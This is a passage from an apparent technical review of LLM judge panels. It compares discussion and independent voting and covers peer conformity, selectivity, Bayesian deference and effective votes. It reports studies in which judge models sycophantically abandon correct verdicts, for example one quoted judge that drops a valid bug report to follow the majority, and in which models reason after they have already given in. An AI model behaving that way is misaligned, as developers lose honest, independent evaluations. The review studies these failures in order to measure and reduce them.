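Nearly all the disagreement disappeared in one round, but the majority verdict became correct on only two more solutions. The mistakes also became harder to spot. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 solutions, and the judges were split on 16 of those. A developer who sent every split verdict to a human would have caught those 16 errors, but the human would have had to check 176 solutions. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 solutions, and all seven judges agreed on every one of them.

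Shu also measured how this loss of disagreement affects an outside check. The check ran each solution on a fifth of the tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result. One vote can change the outcome of a panel of seven only when the panel is split four to three. Replacing each judge in turn on every solution gave 2,037 combinations. Before the discussion, the check changed the outcome in 8 of them, always for the better, and after any round of discussion it changed none.

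The 291 solutions were easier than the ones Shu dropped, because unreadable replies were much more common on contested solutions. Doubao-Seed-1.6 contributed to 256 of the 277 losses in the first round of discussion. Without that judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4 to 95.3 per cent in one round. It also rose from 73.8 to 97.2 per cent in a smaller test on mathematics problems.

### How much of the agreement came from peers

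To find the cause, Shu repeated the first round of discussion under three other conditions. In the first, the prompt asked the judge to take a second careful look and showed no peer verdicts. In the second, the judge saw its peers' real verdicts without their reasons. In the third, it saw random verdicts from invented peers, with stock sentences as reasons. The comparison covers the 280 solutions that had readable verdicts in every condition. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

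| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the increase under full discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The task only (first verdicts) | 121 (43.2%) | – |
| A request for a second look, no peers | 234 (83.6%) | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 219 (78.2%) | 69.0% |
| Real verdicts, no reasons | 251 (89.6%) | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | 263 (93.9%) | 100% |

Judges who saw no peer verdicts converged more than judges who saw random ones. Most of the agreement would therefore have formed anyway, and the random verdicts slightly hindered it. Random verdicts did reproduce 69 per cent of the increase in agreement, but this does not show that judges will follow any vote.

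The direction of the flips looks like better evidence that judges followed the random votes. Leaving out ties, 410 of 458 flips in that condition, or 89.5 per cent, went towards the random majority. However, the random verdicts were not evenly balanced. Each had a probability of 0.82 of being "correct", to match how often the judges themselves had chosen that label. If $X$ is the number of "correct" labels among the six that a judge sees, the chance that an untied majority is "correct" is

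$$\frac{P(X \ge 4)}{P(X \ge 4) + P(X \le 2)} = \frac{0.924}{0.924 + 0.012} \approx 0.99$$

A flip towards the random majority was therefore almost always a flip from "incorrect" to "correct". Most of the solutions were correct, so judges reconsidering without peers probably moved mostly in that direction too. The 89.5 per cent would be evidence that judges followed the majority only if it were clearly higher than the same figure for judges without peers. Drawing the random verdicts at even odds would give a cleaner test, because half the majorities would then oppose the direction judges were already moving.

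The same caution applies to the real discussion, in which 260 of 270 flips (96.3 per cent) went towards the majority of the judge's peers. In the condition without peers, unanimity rose from 121 to 234 solutions, so most flips there must also have gone towards the panel's majority, even though the judges couldn't see it.

The peers' own contribution was unanimous verdicts on 29 more solutions (263 rather than 234), about a fifth of the total increase. Real verdicts account for 17 of the 29. The reasons account for the other 12, about two-fifths of what the peers added, but they raised overall agreement by only 4.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 8.1). Shu notes that even this effect may not be persuasion, because the prompt with reasons was also longer and laid out differently. The 400-character limit could also have weakened the reasons.

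Instability alone does not explain the large effect of a second look. The new prompt included an instruction to look carefully, which the first one lacked, and careful reading may have corrected some hasty mistakes. Repeating the original prompt word for word would separate the effect of careful reading from instability.

Some transcripts do contain capitulations. In one, a judge that had correctly found a bug dropped its objection, writing "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." The judges' flip rates ranged from 0.7 per cent for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1 per cent for Doubao-Seed-1.6, and their ranking was almost the same with random verdicts as with real ones. Shu suggests using invented peers to screen judges for susceptibility, but an unstable judge could also rank high on this test. Comparing a judge's flip rate with and without the invented peers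 would show whether it is susceptible or unstable.

### Sorting flips one by one

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the controls to each flip separately. Their models answered multiple-choice questions instead of grading. Five copies of GPT-4o each answered 4,900 questions alone and disagreed on 1,048. For 1,040 of those, each copy answered again in three separate runs, all starting from the same first answer. It saw no peers in one run, the other copies' answers in another, and their answers and reasoning in the third. This gives 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question.

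The copies changed their answers in 36.98 per cent of cases without peers, 46.85 per cent when shown peers' answers, and 50.56 per cent when shown peers' answers and reasoning. Hao and colleagues sorted the cases as follows.

| What the copy did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Flipped without seeing peers | 1,923 |
| Held firm alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers only | 960 |
| Held firm in both of those runs, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the reasoning | 487 |
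| Never flipped | 1,687 |
| Other patterns | 143 |

They call the 960 cases strict conformity. They make up 29.30 per cent of the 3,277 cases in which the copy held firm alone. The copies flipped 2,436 times after seeing peers' answers, which breaks down as

$$2{,}436 = 1{,}342 + 960 + 134$$

In 1,342 of these cases, the copy also flipped without peers, though not always to the same answer. Another 960 meet the strict definition of conformity. In the remaining 134, the copy kept its answer without peers but, with them, switched to an answer that no peer had given. Counting every flip as conformity would give more than twice the true figure, if the strict definition is right.

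Subtracting the two flip rates gives a lower estimate. Strict conformity amounts to 18.5 per cent of all 5,200 cases, but the flip rate rose by only 9.9 points because peers also prevented flips. In 581 cases, the copy changed its answer when alone but kept it after seeing its peers' answers. Subtracting the rates offsets these cases against the flips that peers caused.

Yet the strict count may be too high, because holding firm once does not prove that a copy is stable. If every copy ignored its peers and flipped at random 37 per cent of the time, 37 per cent of those that held firm alone would still flip in the next run. Whenever such a flip matched a peer's answer, the strict definition would count it as conformity. Running the no-peer condition twice would show how many of the 3,277 "stable" cases change on the second try.

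A further experiment gives firmer evidence that the peers' answers mattered. Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which GPT-4o had kept a wrong answer when alone, and invented its four peers' answers. With no correct peer, the model ended up right 5.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 14.0 per cent with one correct peer, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. The question and the model's first answer stayed the same, and the model never saw any reasoning, so the peers' answers must have caused the difference.

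The wording of the control also matters. On another question set, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7 per cent when told to reconsider. A control that uses the milder wording would make peers look more influential than they are.

Other models behaved very differently. Without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07 per cent. When Qwen3-Plus saw its peers' answers, it changed only 47.83 per cent of its own. Subtracting the rate without peers from the rate with them would suggest that peers have a negative influence on Qwen3-Plus, although it adopted a peer's answer in 169 cases where it had kept its own when alone.

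### Empty reasons and wrong ones

Hao and colleagues also tested how a peer's reasons affect how often a model adopts a wrong answer. In each of 500 cases, the model saw a correct answer, presented as its own earlier choice, and a wrong answer proposed by one peer. The peer gave only the answer, asserted that it was correct, added generic text about how well it fitted the question, or gave a plausible but false argument about the question itself. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

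| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| An assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A specific but false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |
| Rise from generic text to a specific argument, in points | 8.8 | 25.4 | 18.0 |

GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time when the peer gave no reason, and even more often when the peer wrote empty text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to follow a peer that wrote empty text than one that gave no reason, as a careful reader might be. Qwen3-Plus responded to a bare assertion, and adding empty text had no further effect.

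All three models followed the specific argument most often. The additional flips count as persuasion because they depend on the argument's content, but they also made the answers wrong. A judge that responds to content is easier to reason with, but it can also be persuaded by a fluent reviewer who has misread the answer.

The specific arguments were about 100 tokens (word fragments) longer than the generic text, so length may explain part of the increase. The rates are also higher than they would be in an ordinary discussion, because Hao and colleagues picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. In 247 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o had not given the correct answer attributed to it, and in 193 of those it had originally chosen the answer the peer proposed.

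This could have made GPT-4o look more compliant than it is, but probably not by much. In another version of the experiment, it chose the peer's wrong answer 8.2 per cent of the time when it hadn't seen that answer and 63.6 per cent when it had. The generic text barely changed this rate, at 65.6 per cent, while the specific argument again had a clear effect, raising it to 77.8 per cent.

### Selectivity

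A good judge should accept sound objections and reject bad ones. Its selectivity can be written as

$$S = B - H$$

where $B$ is the rate of beneficial adoption, when the judge starts out wrong and a peer offers the right answer, and $H$ is the rate of harmful adoption, when the judge starts out right. A judge that always gives way scores 0, and so does one that never does. A judge that accepts 60 per cent of good corrections and 20 per cent of bad ones scores 40 points.

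The two rates can't be compared directly in a real group, because right answers tend to have more supporters. More than half of the GPT-4o copies that started right and kept their answer when alone shared that answer with three of their four peers, compared with fewer than a third of those that started wrong and had at least one correct peer. Hao and colleagues therefore calculated both rates at each level of support, then averaged each rate across the levels, using the same weights for both.

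| Peers who shared the copy's first answer | Harmful, answers only | Beneficial, answers only | Harmful, with reasoning | Beneficial, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| One | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Two | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| Three | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |
| Weighted average | 24.37% | 33.12% | 32.09% | 40.42% |

Selectivity was $33.12 - 24.37 = 8.75$ points with answers only and $40.42 - 32.09 = 8.33$ points with reasoning. Reading the reasons made the copies change their answers more often, by 7 to 8 points in both directions, but on average they were no better at choosing when to change. The 95 per cent intervals run from about 4 to 13 points in both conditions, so reasoning may still have modestly raised or lowered selectivity.

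The average combines opposite effects. Reasoning improved selectivity from 6.3 to 11.8 points for copies with one supporter and from 11.6 to 18.6 for copies with two. For copies that stood alone, it worsened selectivity from −8.3 to −20.1 points. When a copy was right and all its peers were wrong, seeing their reasoning led it to give up the right answer 95.9 per cent of the time. That figure comes from only 98 cases, but a panel needs to keep a lone judge who has noticed what the others missed.

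The copies had no arguments to evaluate when they saw only answers, so their 8.75-point gain must have another source. Seeing a different answer may have prompted them to check it against the question, and a right answer is more likely to pass that check. They also corrected 727 answers and spoiled 452 when no peers were present. The definition of capitulation covers any flip that the peer's reasons do not explain, so it wrongly includes a judge that sees a bare vote, looks again and finds a real mistake.

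The measure may also underestimate how well the copies told right answers from wrong ones. A copy that was right could switch to any of several wrong answers, but a copy that was wrong could improve only by picking the one right answer among those its peers proposed. A pairwise comparison without ties avoids this imbalance because each judge has only one other answer to switch to. Researchers can measure selectivity in such a comparison if they know which answer is better, as was the case for Shu's code.

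### When following a peer is reasonable

Another judge's verdict is evidence, even without reasons. Suppose a judge is 70 per cent sure that Answer 1 is better, and a reviewer known to be right 80 per cent of the time prefers Answer 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Answer 1 is better becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37$$

The judge should now switch, even though it has not read an argument. If the reviewer is right only half the time, its vote carries no information and the judge should stay at 70 per cent. Shu's prompt presented the random votes as real, and Kapetanovic and colleagues' prompt did the same with random prior scores. Following the votes therefore does not show that a judge uses votes badly.

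To answer this objection, an experimenter has to tell the judge how reliable its peers are, and include peers that are no better than chance. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, did this with questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes, then read another model's supposed answer and accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. The prompt stated that 50 per cent was random chance. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it gave to each option, and compared the change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule requires.

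Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate. But in runs that hid its first answer from it, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. In those runs, when its initial confidence was below about 77 per cent, Gemma switched more than half the time after worthless advice from an adviser that was right only 50 per cent of the time. Some of those switches would have happened without any advice, since Gemma also changed hidden answers when the adviser's answer was missing.

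Gemma changed 39.2 per cent of its answers after opposing advice when its first answer was visible, compared with 85.0 per cent when it was hidden. After a correction for this tendency to keep visible answers, it still gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight. GPT-4o also tended to keep visible answers and gave too much weight to disagreement. The rationality objection therefore explains part of why models follow their peers, but not the size of the effect. This evidence comes from factual questions with two options, and a judge comparing essays may be affected differently.

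Small open models are also swayed more by useful facts about a peer than by less useful ones. *Who Convinced Whom* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) described the same peer as having a strong or poor track record, and as a professor or a member of the public. For Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the track record changed the preference for the peer's answer more than the title did. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

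Essays often have no correct grade to compare with, and the accuracy of a reviewer may be unknown. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, test instead whether a model's beliefs fit together. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, how likely some piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not, and how likely the outcome is given the evidence. The first three answers determine what the fourth should be:

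$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

The researchers then add the same opinion to the prompt, attributing it either to the user or to an unnamed third party. If the model moves further towards that opinion when it is attributed to the user, the extra movement is sycophancy.

A similar calculation could treat a reviewer's vote as the evidence. Suppose a judge gives Answer 2 a 30 per cent chance of being better. It estimates that the reviewer would vote for Answer 2 60 per cent of the time if that answer were better and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. After such a vote, the probability it gives Answer 2 should be $0.18/(0.18 + 0.21)$, or about 46 per cent. If it reports 80 per cent, it has moved further than its own estimates justify. Those estimates may be poor, so this would test only whether the judge is consistent.

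A developer could adapt Jhang's comparison of random and reliable numbers to grading by telling only some judges that the votes they see are random. Those judges should follow the votes less than the others do if they weigh evidence sensibly. Even sensible deference can make a panel's agreement misleading, because if six judges defer to the seventh, the developer sees seven matching verdicts that rest on one judge's reading.

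### Signs in the transcript

Reruns multiply the cost of grading, so a developer might prefer to look for warning signs in discussions that have already taken place. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose four measures of the process, designed for debates without a known right answer:

- *Engagement* is how far participants change their positions, weighted by the quality of their reasons.
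- *Responsiveness* records whether those changes bring a participant closer to what the others thought in the previous round.
- *Influence asymmetry* is high when most of the movement is towards one participant.
- *Balance* is low when the group converges in a single jump or swings back and forth.

For $A$ participants and $T$ rounds, engagement is

$$\frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,\left|x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}\right|$$

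where $x_a^t$ is participant $a$'s position on a five-point scale in round $t$, and $q_a^t$ is the quality of its stated reasoning, which another language model scores from 0 to 1.

Suppose three judges give an essay 2, 4 and 4 points, and the first then raises its score to 4 with an explanation that the scoring model rates at 0.9. That judge adds $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ to the engagement sum and also counts as responsive. The result would be the same if the judge had given in and then written a good explanation. Only the quality score could distinguish persuasion from capitulation, and it depends on a model's reading of the text, as do the sycophancy scores that GPT-5-mini assigned.

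Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by prompting participants to misbehave in debates between GPT-4o models playing politicians. Agreement without evidence lowered engagement by 64 per cent and responsiveness by 31 per cent, so the measures can detect open sycophancy. A judge that gives in during normal grading usually offers a reason, so its sycophancy is harder to detect.

People who compared pairs of transcripts preferred the one with the higher combined score 70 to 75 per cent of the time. A language model's overall rating matched their choice 56 to 63 per cent of the time, and consensus matched it 51 to 57 per cent of the time. However, the instructions asked people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, the same qualities the measures are meant to capture.

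On 100 multiple-choice questions, the combined score also correlated with correct final answers at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the initial majority was wrong, debates with high scores recovered the right answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those with low scores. Some of that difference is built in, because a group can't recover from a wrong majority unless its members change their answers, which raises engagement.

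Low balance is a reason to investigate a panel, but it does not show that the judges influenced one another. A panel that loses nearly all its disagreement in one round would get a balance close to 0, which Pitre and colleagues interpret as premature convergence. Shu's judges lost most of their disagreement in one step even when they saw no peers.

A model may also make its decision before it writes the explanation in the transcript. Batra and colleagues made models choose an answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When a model later changed its answer, this forced choice already matched the new answer 65.4 per cent of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5 per cent for Gemma-4-E4B. The figures were 22.3, 35.4 and 12.6 per cent when the models reconsidered without peers. The models may still have found their peers' arguments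 convincing as they read them, but they often didn't reach their decision through the reasoning they wrote afterwards.

A judge's opinion can also change without the judge saying so. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that models under persuasion rarely mentioned their shifts in opinion, though the shifts showed up in their answers to separate questions. A grading system could ask each judge for a private score after every round and compare it with what the judge writes to the others.

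### Confidence and prediction

In Hao and colleagues' data, a judge's confidence before the discussion was nearly useless for predicting which verdicts were at risk. GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 96.7 per cent in the answers it later changed to conform and 97.4 per cent in those it never changed. The probability it assigned to its chosen answer was slightly more informative, at 85.8 and 88.6 per cent respectively, but it varied by about 20 points within each group.

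Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong link between confidence and changes of mind. They measured confidence before the model had written any reasoning, whereas Hao and colleagues measured it after the model had argued for its answer. Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the verdict varies. Huang and Zhang found that objections had much more effect on verdicts that did. All of these methods predict whether a judge will change its verdict, but they don't predict whether it will have a good reason to.

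Hao and colleagues tried to predict harmful flips from nine facts available before the discussion, including confidence, the length of the reasoning and how the peers' answers were divided. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher risk to a random case where the event happened than to a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.804 for predicting whether a copy would adopt any peer's answer, but only 0.661 (interval 0.629 to 0.692) for predicting harmful flips.

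The division of votes accounted for most of the predictive power. A copy that stands alone against a large group is likely to change its answer, but this doesn't show which side is right. In a separate analysis of only the copies that started out right and held firm alone, features unrelated to the votes had an AUC of 0.479, no better than guessing.

The researchers then tried to protect the copies most at risk by instructing each copy to re-examine the question independently and change its answer only if it found a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong. They began with copies they already knew to be right and stable. Among the 294 of these at highest risk, the instruction reduced harmful adoption from 52.7 to 39.1 per cent and raised accuracy from 42.5 to 57.1 per cent.

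In real use, the correct answer isn't known in advance, so in a realistic version the researchers gave the instruction to the 1,040 copies most likely to adopt a peer's answer, whether their own was right or wrong. The instruction reduced harmful adoptions by 15, beneficial ones by 22, and changes from one wrong answer to another by 57. The copies ended up with 8 fewer correct answers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

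The instruction worked in the earlier test because every copy was right, so resistance could only help. When both right and wrong copies received it, they all became more resistant to changing their answers but no better at judging when to change, even though the instruction explicitly asked for a concrete reason. Hao and colleagues conclude that a useful intervention needs independent evidence of which answer is correct. For code, a partial set of tests can provide that evidence, but it should run before the judges confer, while their disagreements still show which answers need checking.

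## Independent votes compared with discussion

When several judges grade an answer separately, a developer can combine their grades by counting votes. Discussion is worth the extra computation only if it produces better grades than voting does. Many experiments instead compare discussion with a single judge, so the gains they attribute to discussion might also have come from having more judges vote.

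### The jury theorem

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, explains why counting votes can work. Suppose an odd number $n$ of judges each pick the better of two answers with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If independent judges are each right with probability $p$ above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the panel grows. When each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three judges and 90 per cent with nine. If $p$ is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. With nine judges that are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 27 per cent of the time.

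Errors are independent if one judge's mistake on an item doesn't make another judge's mistake on it more likely. If all nine judges accept the same tidy but wrong explanation of why bread goes stale, their nine votes provide no more information than one.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

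$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' votes. If each vote has variance $v$, the average of $n$ votes has variance $v(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. Setting this equal to $v/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance of the average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes, gives the formula. As the panel grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.4 a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent votes.

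Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a company's report on its own product, had Gemini models look at two versions of a web page and predict which had won a real trial with customers. Each panel cast 16 votes, all from one model. The correlation between votes ranged from 0.34 to 0.51, depending on the model and prompt:

$$\frac{16}{1 + 15 \times 0.34} \approx 2.62, \qquad \frac{16}{1 + 15 \times 0.51} \approx 1.85$$

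The 16 votes were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. This estimate uses correlations between votes rather than between errors, so it would count a panel of perfect judges, who would always agree, as one vote. That matters little here, because the judges did only slightly better than chance. Fifteen human specialists who tried the same task were equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes and did no better than chance, so people can share misconceptions too.

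### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measured the correlation between the judges' errors. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On two datasets, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On a third, they chose the better of two explanations. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli also used RewardBench, a set of pairwise comparisons between AI answers, and sampled 1,000 items from each dataset.

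| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (answer pairs) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never did meaningfully better than its best member. However, a developer can identify the best member only by marking a sample of each judge's verdicts. On MNLI, voting was 4.5 points more accurate than picking a judge at random, since the average judge was right 67.5 per cent of the time.

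Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. Defensible readings can't explain the whole result, because RewardBench has fixed right answers and the judges gave the fewest effective votes there.

Using judges from different companies helped very little. The error correlation was about 0.44 on average for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried established methods of weighting the votes, but the stable methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used the correct labels.

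Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, report that weighting judges by their estimated reliability produced better rankings than averaging them equally. Their method averages each judge's preferences over both answer orders, then estimates answer quality and each judge's reliability together, without human labels. Because it learns only from the judges' own comparisons, it can't detect a bias that they all share.

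### Shared errors and agreement from discussion

Kohli's judges never saw one another's verdicts, so their correlation did not come from discussion. Discussion adds further agreement; for example, nearly all the disagreement among Shu's seven judges disappeared in one round. Seven votes with an error correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent votes. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.95, that number falls to about 1.04.

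A developer can separate the two sources of correlated error by calculating the correlation between the judges' errors twice on the same labelled items, first from their separate verdicts and then from their final ones. The correlation can rise even when the grades improve, as happens if the judges correct every mistake except the ones they all make. Comparing the vote's accuracy before and after discussion shows whether the grades improved.

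### Debate compared with a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared voting with debate using five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. They took a majority vote of the copies' first answers, then let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds under three arrangements. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1 per cent for a single copy, 76.9 per cent for the vote and 73.8 per cent for the best form of debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 per cent.

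For Qwen, the whole difference comes from the arithmetic set, where the vote scored 99 per cent and this form of debate scored 76 per cent. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2 per cent and debate averaged 73.4 per cent. The set closest to grading asked which of two assistant replies people had preferred. The best form of debate beat the vote on that set by 2.0 points with Qwen and 4.3 points with Llama, but no method scored above 54 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so these results are weak evidence about competent judges.

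The paper also offers a mathematical reason to expect no gain. It uses belief weights, as in the account of a single concession by the same authors, but here every answer a model reads adds 1 to that answer's weight. Suppose a model has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. It then reads five answers from models that are also right 60 per cent of the time. On average, three of the five are right, and its new chance of being right is

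$$\frac{6+3}{10+5} = 0.6$$

The chance of a correct answer rises from 60 to 73 per cent if all five answers in a debate are right, and falls to 40 per cent if all are wrong. The average across debates stays at 60 per cent, which makes the process a martingale.

Debate can make a majority vote less accurate by making the models' answers less independent. If five models answer independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If debate makes them always agree but leaves each model's accuracy at 60 per cent, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

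The result assumes that a model is as likely to be right as the average of the models it reads, and that an answer adds the same weight whether the reasons for it are good or bad. The first assumption fails when one judge knows more than the others, and the second fails when right answers come with more convincing arguments. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that accuracy rises on average if models give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a more favourable theorem that Hu and colleagues reached from different assumptions. Under that theorem, debate can beat the initial vote if certain conditions hold, including that a correct answer is present at the start.

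The martingale also fails if models follow the majority more strongly than in the formula. If all five models in the example adopted the majority's answer, each would improve from 60 to 68 per cent, but the vote would stay at 68. Choi and colleagues made copies of Qwen keep or adopt the majority answer more often, which raised the average accuracy of debate to at most 76.3 per cent, just below the 76.9 per cent of a plain vote. In another version, a copy that gave the right answer kept it from then on, and accuracy reached 83.6 per cent. But that version requires the answer key, and it would improve accuracy even if the models were guessing.

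### Ten copies that revise alone

Debate gives each model another chance to think, which a vote on first answers does not. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, controlled for this. Teams of ten copies of one model answered hard mathematics and science questions, revised their answers twice and then voted. The experimenters compared three versions:

- *Debate.* Each copy read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasons.
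- *Self-correction.* Each copy saw only its own previous answer.
- *Noise.* Each copy read reasons that other copies had given for unrelated problems.

The self-correcting copies never interacted, so their result is a vote among separate revisions. The table gives accuracy, and cost in tokens per question.

| Questions and model | One copy, first answer | Debate | Noise | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
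|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
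| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate was less accurate than self-correction in all six comparisons and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because every copy of the model had to read the others' reasons. The differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Apart from Qwen on GSM-Hard, each comparison used only 100 questions, run three times. The margins of error appear to have been calculated as if these runs covered 300 separate questions, so they are probably too narrow.

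Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three kinds of failure. In the first, *sycophantic conformity*, copies adopt the team's most common answer, which they did up to 85.5 per cent of the time. This rate includes switches to correct answers and doesn't distinguish copies that were persuaded from copies that gave in.

*Contextual fragility* occurs when reading peers' reasons disrupts a model's correct answer. Ministral lost 70.0 per cent of its correct answers this way on GSM-Hard, but the 350-token limit on replies may be partly responsible. In a pilot on MMLU-Hard, Ministral often reached that limit before giving a readable answer, so the experimenters raised it to 1,024 tokens for those questions, but not for GSM-Hard.

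*Consensus collapse* means that at least one copy of the model has the right answer but the vote produces a wrong one. It happened on up to 32.3 per cent of questions after debate. But on GSM-Hard it was more common after self-correction than after debate for both Qwen (9.3 per cent of questions against 5.7) and Llama (13.7 against 9.3), so a high rate does not show that debate caused it. A better sign of harm from debate is a drop in how often at least one copy has the right answer. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, this was 64.5 per cent of questions after debate and 70.3 per cent after self-correction. For Ministral, it was 53.0 and 67.0 per cent.

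Giving more weight to confident copies would probably not have helped much, because after debate their stated confidence was only 0.5 to 7.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Newer models may change their answers less during discussion than older, small ones. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups that included GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling debated 50 opinion questions. Members ended with the option they had started with in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons. Telling them to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement they reported, but few changed their answers. If judges behave the same way, a vote after discussion will nearly repeat the vote before it. But opinion questions contain no mistakes to correct, so judges might change their answers more when grading.

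### Where discussion improved grading

The best evidence for discussion in grading comes from Li and colleagues. GPT-3.5 improved a great deal after discussion with GPT-4, but the pair did little or no better than GPT-4 alone. Pairing two equally strong judges worked somewhat better. GPT-4 and a copy run at a higher temperature separately agreed with human preferences on 72.9 and 75.7 per cent of the Reddit questions. Together, they matched human preferences on 75.7 to 77.9 per cent.

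The prompt affected the result. With a generic prompt and a random leader, GPT-4 and Claude together reached 68.6 per cent, less than GPT-4 alone. They reached 74.3 per cent when the prompt listed explicit criteria and reminded each judge of its role. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) similarly has small models establish a shared rubric before a critic and a defender argue about whether a reply is safe.

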